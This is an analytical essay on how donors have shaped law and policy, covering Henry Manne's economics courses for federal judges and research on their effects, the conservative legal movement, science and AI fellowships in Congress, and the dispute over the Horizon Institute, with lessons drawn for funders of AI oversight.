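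In *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines, and the Origins of the Law and Economics Movement*, Gindis and Medema argue that Manne succeeded partly because law schools wanted more social science and the rival "law and society" movement, which drew on sociology, had failed to supply it. American doctors left a similar gap for bioethicists. Manne already had a course to offer when law professors wanted one, and Olin had money for the schools that hired them.

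Olin got the law and economics field it had paid for, but not quite the defenders of free markets it had hoped for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Influence of the Olin Programs in Law and Economics at Yale* notes that moderate liberals came to dominate the subject as it became respectable.

### The course for judges

Manne invited every federal judge to learn economics, though he knew none of them. He hoped 25 would attend the first course, held in November 1976 at a resort on Key Largo, Florida, and 19 came. The organisers paid the judges' expenses, and later courses welcomed their families.

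*The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler, 1999) gives the fullest account. Butler is a sympathetic witness, since Manne administered the Olin Fellowship that paid for his law degree and later became his boss, although Butler also resigned from Manne's centre in anger. Manne admitted judges in the order they applied, so that no one would suspect him of selecting judges whom particular donors hoped to influence, or of favouring appeal judges over trial judges. From the second year until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could take.

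The first course lasted two and a half weeks, because Manne believed that two or three days of economics would do more harm than good. Classes ran six days a week and sometimes went on until ten at night. At meals, each instructor sat at a different table to steer the conversation towards economics. A judge from Florida suggested that everyone drop formal titles, which helped the judges ask questions like ordinary students.

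Manne's program mostly taught judges about prices, incentives and property rights, and left them to work out what these meant for the law. When they asked how to use the material, Manne told them "that's your problem". The program's teachers included two Nobel laureates, Milton Friedman, a leading advocate of free markets, and Paul Samuelson, a liberal. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended, including the future Supreme Court justices Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal who praised the program warmly.

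The teaching was less balanced than the list of names suggests. George Priest, who also taught on the course, recalled that Manne kept liberal economists to subjects where they could do little to advance liberal policies. Samuelson usually talked about personal investment. Orley Ashenfelter, another prominent economist, showed how weather predicts wine quality and then held a tasting. The conservative teachers covered regulation and antitrust, the law against monopolies.

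### Did the judges decide cases differently?

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, compared judges' decisions before and after the course. Imagine two appeal judges on the same court, one of whom attended in 1978 and the other in 1982. From 1979 to 1981, only the first had taken the course. If the first judge's votes changed during those years and the second's did not, the course is a likely reason. The study combines many such comparisons in one equation:

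Decision = judge's usual tendency + court's average that year + γ × course + chance

Here "course" is 0 before a judge attends and 1 afterwards, so γ measures the change. Courts assign most cases roughly at random, so judges who had attended should have received the same mix of cases as their colleagues.

The researchers measured economic language with a program that places words with similar meanings close together. They calculated how close each opinion came to terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". The table gives the main results from the article's October 2024 manuscript, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from its standard errors.

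| Outcome after the course | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language, within six years | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Economic language, whole career | +0.03 standard deviations | −0.16 to 0.21 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies, within six years | +16 points | 3 to 29 |
| The same votes, whole career | +17 points | 8 to 27 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | +6 points | 1 to 12 |
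| Length of sentence | +20% | 0 to 43% |

A standard deviation measures how much opinions usually differ, so 0.36 is a noticeable but modest shift. The shift was larger before 1987, at almost half a standard deviation. The effect probably shrank because judges who attended later had already met these ideas elsewhere, often through young clerks who had learned economics at law school.

The votes against agencies matter more, because appeal judges' rulings bind lower courts. The agencies included the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces workers' right to organise. One graduate of the course, E. Grady Jolly, wrote a 1993 ruling that rejected the environmental agency's attempt to charge local companies for a new water supply after pollution. Other courts have since cited it more than 200 times. Nobody can know how Jolly would have ruled without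 the course, but the citations show that one trained judge's decision can come up in many later cases.

The change in sentencing is the strangest result, since Manne's course paid little attention to criminal law. Its teachers did explain deterrence, the idea that heavier penalties discourage crime, and judges may have applied it to sentencing on their own. But they could equally have learned from economics that prison is expensive and keeps people from working.

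#### How far to trust the estimates

Ash and colleagues could not rule out that judges chose to attend just as their views were changing. First-come admission reduced this problem because some judges had to wait when the course was full, but judges still decided when to apply. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already moving against the agencies in the years just before they attended. That movement disappeared when the researchers adjusted for each judge's own trend, and the effect of the course remained.

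Some results also depend on how the researchers weighted the data. They gave each judge equal weight in each year, but when they gave busier courts and years more weight, the effects on language and on votes against agencies were no longer clear. An appendix gives the average rate of votes against these agencies as 87%. That is surprisingly high, since courts usually side with federal agencies, and it leaves little room for a 16-point rise, so other researchers should check how the data record these votes.

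The comparison covers only judges who attended at some point, so it cannot show how the course would have affected judges who never wanted to go. It also cannot separate the effect of the lessons from that of the contact that followed. Manne's centre sent graduates reading material and invited them back for further courses, where they met economists and like-minded judges. A funder who copied the lectures without the continuing contact might get a smaller effect.

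Earlier drafts reported quite different numbers. When The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative* appeared in 2018, the estimates were 5 points for votes against agencies and 7% for sentence length. By Ash and colleagues' March 2019 draft, they were about 10 points and 13%. That draft also found that economic language spread to colleagues who had not attended, but the final version found little sign of this. The 2022 draft reported that trained judges were more lenient in antitrust cases, but the final analysis had only about 100 suitable cases and was inconclusive. The 2017 draft and the final version both reported sentences 20% longer, but the match is a coincidence because the 2017 figure described sentences after a 2005 Supreme Court ruling that gave judges more freedom.

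The drafts also differ on drug crimes. The final version found smaller effects on drug sentences and linked this to Friedman, who argued in class for legalising drugs. That explanation deserves little weight because a footnote in the 2019 draft reported the largest effects for drug crimes.

The biggest revision was to the share of the courts' move to the right that the course could explain, which fell from 28% to 42% in the 2019 draft to just 10% in the final version. The 10% comes from multiplying a 5-point effect by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points out of a total rise of 20. But the 5-point estimate, which covers conservative votes in economic cases over a judge's whole career, has a range that includes zero. The course very likely changed some judges' decisions, but no precise figure for its overall effect on American law is reliable.

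### The Horowitz Report and the Federalist Society

Other conservative attempts to influence the courts were going badly in the 1970s. Business donors had paid for a network of public-interest law firms, nonprofits that bring cases for a cause. Each firm covered one region, so none became expert in a single area of law, and the most important legal disputes were national by then. The firms mostly reacted to cases liberals had started.

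Their donors were also unreliable allies. Muehlhauser, following the political scientist Steven Teles, reports that local businessmen generally gave up their principles when these threatened their profits. For example, if a city gave one bus company a monopoly, a law firm that believed in free markets ought to challenge it, but the bus company's owner might be on the firm's board.

In 1980 Michael Horowitz, a lawyer and former liberal Democrat, set out these failings in a report for the Scaife Foundation, a major conservative donor. He told conservatives to organise around issues instead of regions, to move most of their work to Washington and to depend less on business. He also wanted them to compete for able students by making a moral case for their ideas. He thought they should spend less on briefs supporting one side in other people's lawsuits, which were easy to count but achieved little.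 The Atlantic's *The Other Memo That Started the Conservative Legal Movement* treats the report as the place to start for understanding how conservatives came to control the courts.

Donors read Horowitz's advice and moved their money. A second generation of firms followed, including the Center for Individual Rights in 1989 and the Institute for Justice in 1991. Both brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some of them. Teles judges that none of the first firms came close to their record. Horowitz's advice was probably only part of the reason, because Presidents Reagan and Bush had appointed many conservative judges by then, and a first-generation firm might also have done better before those judges.

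The Federalist Society began in the early 1980s among conservative law students who felt out of place at mostly liberal schools. Its debates, often against a liberal, gave members practice defending their ideas before people who disagreed. As the students became clerks, professors, officials and judges, they kept in touch through the Society. An official looking for a lawyer who shared the administration's views could ask people who had known the candidates for years. Without this network, each new organisation would have had to find its own recruits and experts. Leonard Leo, a senior officer of the Society for many years, later advised Donald Trump on whom to nominate to the Supreme Court.

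Manne's course and the Society reinforced each other to some extent. Ash and colleagues found that Republican-appointed judges who took the course were more likely to join the Society than those who did not. The course made no such difference to Democratic appointees.

### What Teles learned from the movement

Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) ends with advice for people who want to repeat the movement's success. He thinks conservatives benefited most from being honest about their failures. Horowitz's report criticised nearly every organisation that conservative donors were funding, and the donors listened. In AI safety, where a few funders support most organisations, a grantee has strong reasons to keep such criticism private. A funder could pay someone with no prospect of a future grant to write a similar report, then send it to every other funder.

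Change came mainly from new organisations, while the older ones adapted late or never. The donors made many speculative grants, watched the results and gave more to people they had come to trust. They were also willing to wait decades. Teles thinks their personal judgement of these people often worked better than numerical targets, because a change in legal opinion is hard to measure. Following this advice is riskier in AI safety, because trust in people one knows well can easily become the insularity that critics already see in the field.

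Teles also warns against copying organisations. The Federalist Society met a particular need because conservative law students were isolated and had nowhere to argue about their ideas. AI safety students now have courses, fellowships and crowded conferences, but many lack regular argument with capable people who disagree with them. A debating society could therefore be useful to them for a different reason.

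The most valuable results were often by-products. Professors and judges came to Manne's courses because they found them interesting, and the friendships they made there later helped spread the ideas. If Manne had invited judges to a networking event for conservative lawyers, most would have stayed away.

These lessons come from one movement that succeeded, so they are open to survivorship bias. Reviewers of Teles's book also disagree about what mattered. *What Consequences Do Ideas Have*, a critical review, ranks law and economics in the law schools as the least important part of the movement, behind the law firms and the Federalist Society. *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism* (Somin, 2009) concludes more broadly that voters' demand for legal change achieves little without trained advocates and willing judges to carry it out. Hartford made the opposite mistake in geriatrics by training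 specialists before anyone was ready to pay for them.

### Did the ideas win because they suited the rich?

A critic could say that companies wanted weaker regulation and paid for ideas that justified it, so none of this depended on good teaching or strategy.

Muehlhauser takes this explanation seriously in his account of neoliberalism, the wider movement for free markets. The movement began with 26 thinkers who met in 1938. In 1947 Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society to keep such people in contact, and he also persuaded donors not to expect quick political results. Muehlhauser thinks the usual history, which credits this patience for the movement's success, understates the role of luck, and he suspects that help from big business mattered most.

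Manne's fundraising fits this view. He asked eleven large companies for $10,000 each, stressing how economics applied to antitrust, and ten of them gave money within weeks. By 1980 his centre had 105 corporate contributors. Judges also seem to have changed their votes most clearly in cases about labour and environmental rules, where the donors had a lot at stake.

But the first conservative law firms, which were closer to business than Manne's centre was, failed partly because they depended on business money. Judges also seem to have imposed longer prison sentences, though companies had little to gain from them. Environmentalism changed American law in the same years, even though it cost many large companies money.

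The comparison with law and society is less conclusive. The Russell Sage Foundation supported that movement in the 1960s, but no industry had much reason to take over the funding. It may have lost because it lacked rich allies, or because economics gave judges a simple method they could apply to almost any case. Ash and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that judges trusted economists partly because a scholar with a reputation to protect cannot tailor the analysis to suit a donor.

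Each explanation is probably true of a different stage. Wealthy interests kept an expensive course running for more than twenty years, and good teaching made busy judges want to attend. A funder of AI oversight can copy the teaching but can expect less help from business. AI companies can also pay for their own courses. Amazon, Google and Qualcomm have supported the Global Antitrust Institute at George Mason University, where Manne had moved his centre. The institute teaches competition officials and judges from other countries.

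### Teaching officials about AI

Public bodies already pay for some of this teaching. The Federal Judicial Center, the education and research agency of the American federal courts, published an introduction to AI for judges in 2023. The three people who wrote it had earlier written a guide on the subject for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy helped launch with $55 million. A private donor thus supported the early work, and the courts decided whether judges should receive it.

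A 2022 US law requires AI training for federal employees who buy technology, and the General Services Administration has run classes for thousands of government staff. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, whose supporters include technology companies, began a three-day course for congressional staff in 2022. UNESCO offers judges and court staff a free online course on AI and the rule of law. In 2024, it reported that 44% of the people it surveyed who work in courts and legal systems had used AI tools in their work, but only 9% said their organisation had provided guidance or training.

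Organisers usually report how many people attended and whether they liked the course. Nobody appears to have compared officials' decisions before and after one of these AI courses, as Ash and colleagues did for judges, so the courses' effects on policy are unknown.

Research on other subjects suggests that officials act on what they learn. Ash and colleagues cite a study of American utility regulators, who set prices more in line with standard financial theory after taking a finance course. They also cite an experiment in Brazil in which researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns became about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. A short briefing was enough because the mayors only had to decide whether to send a letter, but a judge deciding whether a company tested its AI model properly needs to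 understand much more.

#### What to teach, and for how long

Manne could teach price theory from standard textbooks. AI safety has no equivalent, and researchers still disagree about basic questions, such as what counts as scheming. A course that presented the field's most worrying claims as settled would mislead officials, and they would trust the course less once they heard the counterarguments. Teaching them how to judge evidence about a model would be safer.

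For example, a company might tell a court that its model could not have helped a criminal write a computer virus, because the model had failed a test of that ability. A trained judge would ask how hard the testers had tried. They might have given the model one attempt when a criminal would make a hundred, or withheld tools that any user could download. The judge could also ask whether the company had tested the version it released. These questions favour neither side, since a good test would support the company's claim.

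Manne's preference for long courses is harder to apply to AI because the subject changes quickly. A judge can still use the price theory of 1976, but someone who learned in 2024 what AI models could do would now be badly out of date. Suresh Naidu, one of the researchers who studied the judges, told The Intercept that economics had moved on while the version in the courts had "got fossilized". Knowledge of AI could become outdated in the same way within two or three years. A week on methods that change slowly, followed by a one-day update every six months, would suit the subject better than a single fortnight at the start.

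The audience also affects how long the teaching lasts. Federal judges serve for life, so one course can influence decisions for decades. Legislators have little time and rely on staff who often leave within a few years, so a funder would have to repeat the course for each new group. Regulators fall in between. The officials who will read AI companies' incident reports under New York's RAISE Act are a good group to start with because there are few of them, they will use the material every week, and their employer can say what they need to know. These courses complement salaried fellows in public offices, who can help with a particular question but usually leave after a year or two.

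### Whether donors should teach judges at all

A course is worth funding only if it changes decisions, but if it does, private donors have altered how the state treats people who never heard the lessons and had no chance to answer them. If the sentencing estimate is right, then for every hundred people convicted in these judges' courts, about six more went to prison after the judge took an economics course, without knowing that the course had anything to do with it.

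The problem is worst with judges. A company may not write privately to a judge about its own case. But Manne's corporate donors, many of which regularly had cases in the federal courts, could pay for judges to have two weeks of lessons on the costs of regulation. Most of the judges the Washington Post interviewed in 1980 said they had not known who the donors were and that knowing would not have affected their decisions.

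Manne's defenders have good replies. Judges chose to attend, and they form their views from books, law schools and conversations that private money also supports. Many of them had handled complicated economic cases with no training in economics. Robert Carter, a trial judge who called himself a social progressive, disliked the teachers' views on race and social policy but valued the course because it taught him to compare the cost of a social benefit with the gain. The training may also have improved judges' work, since another study found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with this kind of training. But Ash and colleagues found that later courts did not cite the graduates' opinions any more often than before.

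A change in one direction does not prove a course was biased. If judges had been approving badly designed regulations, accurate teaching would also have led them to vote against the agencies more often. But outsiders can't easily tell accurate teaching from persuasion when the donors benefit from the result, so the organisers need to earn trust in other ways.

Disclosure helps a little, but it has not ended the arguments over privately funded courses for judges. Since 2007, the federal courts have required organisers of many such courses to reveal who pays for them, and judges to report that they attended. The Environmental Law Institute has taught more than 2,000 judges about climate science since 2018, and Republican politicians accuse it of preparing them to rule against oil companies. The institute replies that it teaches established science and takes no side in any case. Teachers of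 AI safety can expect a similar accusation once an AI company loses a major lawsuit before a judge they have taught.

Donors who want judges to understand AI should leave the teaching to the courts' own education bodies. They can pay for research and draft materials, as Open Philanthropy's grant to Georgetown did, and let the courts choose the teachers and change the syllabus. The courts could ask an AI company's expert and one of the company's critics to examine the same disputed test in class, which would be fairer than having the critic teach an unrelated subject. Donors have more freedom with legislators and their staff, who expect to hear from interested parties and can easily invite the other side.

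## Placing fellows in government

Legislators who have taken a course on AI still need someone to analyse upcoming bills. Scientific societies have supplied such people since 1973 by paying scientists to work in congressional offices for a year. These fellowships have caused little controversy, but when a single donor began funding a similar programme, mostly for experts in AI and biotechnology, critics soon accused it of trying to influence legislation.

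### The science fellowships of 1973

In the early 1970s, few congressional staff had scientific training, and Congress depended on the president's agencies for technical advice even when it doubted those agencies' plans. Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. In 1973, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and societies of physicists, mechanical engineers and electrical engineers together sent seven fellows to Capitol Hill.

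About thirty societies now sponsor congressional fellows. Each society picks its own fellow, usually someone with a doctorate, and pays the stipend. AAAS gives all the fellows about two weeks of training in how Congress works, and then they interview with members and committees. Offices and fellows can turn each other down, so a society cannot send its fellow to a particular senator. During the year the fellow takes instructions from the office and does much the same work as other staff, such as writing memos and preparing questions for hearings.

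In the early 1980s AAAS also began placing fellows in executive agencies, which came to host most of each year's class. About 4,000 people held AAAS fellowships of either kind in the first fifty years. The agencies normally pay for the fellowships, which is good evidence that they find the fellows useful, but this also makes the fellowships depend on the agencies' budgets. When the Trump administration closed USAID, the foreign aid agency, in 2025, the fellows there lost their host agency.

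AAAS estimates that around half of its fellows stay in policy work. Most of the others return to research or go into industry, but they can still contribute to policy later. The physicist Rush Holt, for example, went back to teaching after a fellowship in the early 1980s, then won a seat in the House in 1998. During his sixteen years there, he tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had closed in 1995.

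Evaluations have mostly relied on surveys of what fellows and their supervisors thought of the programme. Both groups tend to like it, but supervisors have good reason to, since they get a scientist's work free for a year. Such surveys cannot show whether the fellows improved any laws.

Having many sponsors probably did more for the programme's reputation than any rule. An office might take a geologist one year and an engineer the next, each from a different society, so nobody could plausibly claim that one sponsor was directing the advice. But all thirty societies have an interest in higher government spending on research, and having many sponsors does not protect against a bias they share.

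AI brought the programme closer to the companies its fellows might help regulate. Akin's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* lists six AI fellows whom AAAS placed with five senators and the Senate Banking Committee. Some had worked at Microsoft, Meta or Google. Senator Mark Kelly's fellow had worked on machine learning and Mars rover operations at NASA, according to Wagstaff's *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for the AI group, so the programme's usual spread of sponsors did not protect it from the industry's influence.

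TechCongress, which former House staffer Travis Moore founded about a decade ago, applies the same model to technologists. It has placed 140 people in congressional offices, according to the Roll Call column *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces 15 fellows for 2026. The program placed 14 in 2025 and had hoped to recruit 20 in 2026. Each fellow reports to a senior staffer in the office, and equal numbers work for Democrats and Republicans.

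### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

Remco Zwetsloot had the idea for Horizon while he was hiring staff for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He met many people who understood AI but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls that Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project at first because he had never run a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows in 2022. Horizon then became a separate organisation and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

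According to Horizon's notice for its 2027 class, published in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March in how the government works and how to write for officials. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in policy. In April and May they approach the offices they want to join, and Horizon helps with introductions and interviews. Most receive more than one offer. They usually start in the summer. Fellows stay for a year and junior fellows for six months, and both can apply for a second term. The host directs and supervises all their work. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, can go only to think tanks.

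Pay has risen since the early classes. In July 2026, Horizon also advertised a Rapid Response Fellowship for people who could immediately start work on AI security in executive agencies. The table combines the two notices with the figures Zwetsloot gave in 2023. The Rapid Response figures come from Ogar (2026), *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*.

| Type of fellow | Base salary in 2023 | Latest advertised salary |
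|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | $70,000 | $78,000 |
| Fellow | $105,000 | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | not offered | $190,000 or more |
| Rapid Response fellow | not offered | $170,000 to $200,000 or more |
| Rapid Response senior fellow | not offered | $250,000 or more |

In 2023 Zwetsloot said that Horizon should not pay so much that it attracted people who would never work for a government salary. The main federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000, so a Rapid Response senior fellow who moved to a permanent post on that scale would take a large pay cut. The higher pay makes sense because Horizon designed that programme to fill urgent gaps and does not expect it to start careers. But a funder should not expect as many of these fellows to stay in government.

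#### How many fellows, and what they do next

Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by January 2026 and was training another 35, its largest class so far, according to its job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). It had also begun a part-time course that served more than 60 people in its first two rounds and committed about $400,000 to help them change careers. Horizon said a shortage of its own staff limited its growth more than anything else.

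Horizon's claims about its alumni have become more modest as the number of alumni has grown. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated profile from a group that advises donors, reports that every fellow had found a placement and that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. Horizon had placed just over 50 people by then, and some had not yet finished. The January 2026 advert still gives a 100% placement rate but says only that "a large majority" of alumni stay. The notice for the 2027 class says that over 90% moved into full-time policy or government jobs.

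This does not mean alumni have started to leave. An advert that Rise carried for the previous class also gave the figure as "more than 90%", and one or two departures are enough to bring it below 100%. Horizon's figure is much higher than AAAS's estimate, but Horizon chooses people who want to change careers, while many AAAS fellows come from universities and intend to go back. Horizon also counts jobs at think tanks, so the share working in government must be lower.

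Other fellowships in Washington don't place fellows in government. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes fellows who spent June to August researching AI governance, each with an expert supervisor. This arrangement avoids most of the conflicts that arise when a donor pays someone working in a senator's office. But the fellows learn less about how an office decides which problems to take up, and no official has to listen to them.

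### The dispute over Horizon

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) found Horizon fellows in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning to require developers of advanced AI to get a licence. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and on two important congressional committees.

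The critics were partly worried about priorities. Open Philanthropy was most concerned about catastrophes that future AI systems might cause. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that people from Open Philanthropy's network would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, added that Congress pays attention to technology so rarely that it might get only one chance to act.

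Critics also worried about the funders' ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million. Raji argued that licensing would protect such companies from smaller rivals. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not draft laws or advise legislators on subjects where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy experts through a friendly foundation.

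Zwetsloot replied that Horizon took no policy positions and did not select fellows for their views on AI risk or send them to particular offices. It also refuses money from donors who want specific policy results. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to his charitable work, and Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that rules for the most capable models would burden the largest companies most. Several host offices said senior staff supervised their fellows. Young's office pointed out that its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on a law to support American chip-making.

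A document from August 2022 weakened the defence, because in it Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview, so the document does not show that anyone rejected an applicant for disagreeing. But it does suggest that the first fellows were more worried about catastrophes than a random group of AI experts would have been.

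Host control does not remove this kind of influence. Suppose a senator asks a fellow for five AI problems that deserve a hearing. A fellow who worries about engineered viruses will write a different list from one who worries about biased hiring software, even if both are honest and nobody has told them what to write. The senator can then choose freely, but only among the problems on the list. But offices interview fellows before accepting them and can ask what they care about. They also hear from many other people, including lobbyists. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year and Google spent $16.5 million, both much more than Horizon's early budgets.

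The headline's claim that the network "took over Washington" went well beyond the evidence. Politico showed that fellows worked for influential people, but not that they changed those people's minds. Congress has not passed a licensing law in the three years since. But Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and outsiders cannot judge a fellow's influence without knowing what the fellow does.

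#### Later criticism

By late 2025 the complaints had moved to controls on selling advanced chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, had introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks was already known for tough views on China, so he might well have introduced it without the fellow. The Senate included the measure in its annual defence bill, but the final act left it out.

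The accusations of 2023 and 2025 are hard to reconcile. In 2023, critics quoted by Politico thought that Horizon's fellows might help large AI companies by supporting licences. In 2025, the Washington Examiner focused on a bill that would have made it harder for Nvidia, one of the largest companies in the industry, to sell abroad. A simpler explanation that fits both is that many people in Horizon's network take the dangers of AI seriously and support whatever rules they think will reduce them. Voters are still entitled to know that they hold this view.

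Horizon's hosts have become more varied. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Fellows have also gone to the White House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Someone close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows doubted the case for export controls. Other fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI.

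This has not made the network politically safe. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that in September Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and one of his under secretaries called it dangerous. Two months earlier, Horizon had listed the defence department among its alumni's employers. There is no sign that agencies have stopped taking Horizon fellows, but an administration could quickly stop taking them because no host has to renew a placement.

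### What the ethics rules cover

The rules are stricter in agencies than in Congress. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a nonprofit can lend someone to a federal agency and go on paying the salary, normally for up to two years. The law's definition of an agency includes bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office but not members' own offices, where House and Senate rules apply, although Politico and the Washington Examiner both report that the law covers congressional fellows.

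People on loan to an agency are subject to the same criminal conflict-of-interest law as its employees. They may not work on a matter in which they or their outside employer have a financial stake. For example, a fellow who still owned OpenAI shares would have to sell them or stay out of decisions that affected the company. But a Horizon fellow's employer is Horizon, and the law does not count the financial interests of Horizon's donors, so the fellow could work on a rule that affected Anthropic even if a donor owned part of the company.

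That law does not cover people who work for Congress. The Senate requires staff paid by outside sources to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct if they work full-time for more than ninety days. If they work for more than four weeks, their supervisor must also tell the Senate's ethics committee who pays them and how much. The House allows fellowships that are mainly for the fellow's education, and under its guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that benefit the sponsor.

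The House guidance sounds close to what Stretton wanted, but how close depends on what "benefit" means. If a fellow drafts a bill to make AI companies report accidents, Horizon gains nothing, but a donor who believes in such laws gets something it wanted, though no money. Neither chamber appears to have changed its rules since the Politico article.

### Which safeguards would help

The three programmes protect themselves in different ways.

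| Programme | Who pays the fellows | Latest class | Party balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS, in Congress | About thirty scientific societies | About 30 | Left to fellows and offices |
| TechCongress | The nonprofit, from donations | 15 | Equal numbers |
| Horizon | The nonprofit, from foundations and individuals | 35, including agencies and think tanks | Nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones by late 2025 |

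Placing fellows with both parties counters the charge that a programme favours one side in elections. It does little to limit the influence of a donor's views on AI, because a Republican and a Democrat could each receive a fellow who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.

Having several funders helps more, but only if the programme could survive without the largest. Horizon takes no money from companies or governments, according to fundsforNGOs, a stricter rule than AAAS followed for its AI fellows. It also has donors not tied to Open Philanthropy. But Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first independent year. When Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer.

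Recusal works when a donor's interest is narrow. If a donor owned shares in a company that was trying to buy another, the fellow could leave that merger to a colleague. But a donor who wants to reduce the risks of AI has an interest in almost every AI bill, so an AI fellow who stepped aside each time would have almost no work to do.

A ban on fellows drafting laws would be hard to apply. In a small office, the person who understands the subject often writes the first outline of a bill, and the chamber's lawyers turn it into legal language. If a fellow wrote a memo instead and a colleague copied its recommendations into the outline, the fellow would have just as much influence, but the public would find it harder to see.

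Skaggs and Venkatasubramanian both complained that people could not see who was behind the fellows. Disclosure would address this and take little effort. The House publishes what it pays each employee, but those records omit fellows paid by outside organisations. Horizon lists its fellows online, though a citizen reading about a new bill would have to know to look there. Each office could name its fellows on its own website, along with the organisation that pays them, its largest donors and the subjects they work on. Horizon could require this of every host. The few offices that refused would be the ones most likely to cause a scandal later.

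The best way to give Congress less reason to suspect fellows' advice would be to copy the scientific societies. A statistics society, a nurses' association and a bar association could each choose and pay for one AI fellow, and Horizon could train them all. Some fellows would care most about catastrophes, and others about hospital software or unfair evidence in court. Horizon's current donors could pay for the training and offer each society half of its first fellow's salary. The donors would lose some control over who became a fellow, and some fellows would work on problems the donors consider minor.

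### Experts whom Congress pays itself

No member of the House appears to employ anyone who works only on AI, but in October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised for an AI fellow to join his personal staff in the next Congress. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, thinks Moran is the first member to recruit someone directly for this purpose. Moran had already introduced a bill to make frontier AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He does not sit on the committees that handle most AI legislation, so he cannot rely on their experts.

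It is unclear who will pay this fellow. Moran's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the job a "paid position" in his Washington office, and Irwin does not mention an outside sponsor. The salary therefore probably comes from the office's own budget, as an ordinary aide's would, but since the title is "fellow," a nonprofit could pay some or all of it.

An aide on the office's payroll owes the job to the member alone, and the public can look up the salary. But House members may employ only 18 permanent staff, who must also answer letters, run local offices and follow every other subject. Hiring an AI specialist fills one of those places, which an outside-paid fellow would leave open. A member who uses one of the 18 on AI therefore shows real demand for the expertise, much as an agency does when it pays for an AAAS fellow.

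Committees employ most of the AI experts in Congress, and the majority party chooses most committee staff. When the majority changes, some of the losing party's specialists lose their jobs, and the winning party has to look for replacements. Fellowships cannot prevent this turnover, but they could make it easier to manage if they keep people from both parties ready to fill these jobs.

A shared office would last longer and serve everyone. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote about 750 reports in 23 years, under a board of 12 legislators split evenly between the parties. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million. Congress's audit agency has had a technology team since 2019. The team has grown from 49 people to more than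 100, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute considers it only "better than nothing".

Congress is considering several ways to bring more technical expertise into government. The AI Talent Act, announced in December (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025), would make it easier for agencies to hire technical experts. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) describes a new bill to revive that office, the latest of many attempts. Kosar thinks little stands in the way except Congress's own reluctance, since it can fund such offices at whatever level it likes. Voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

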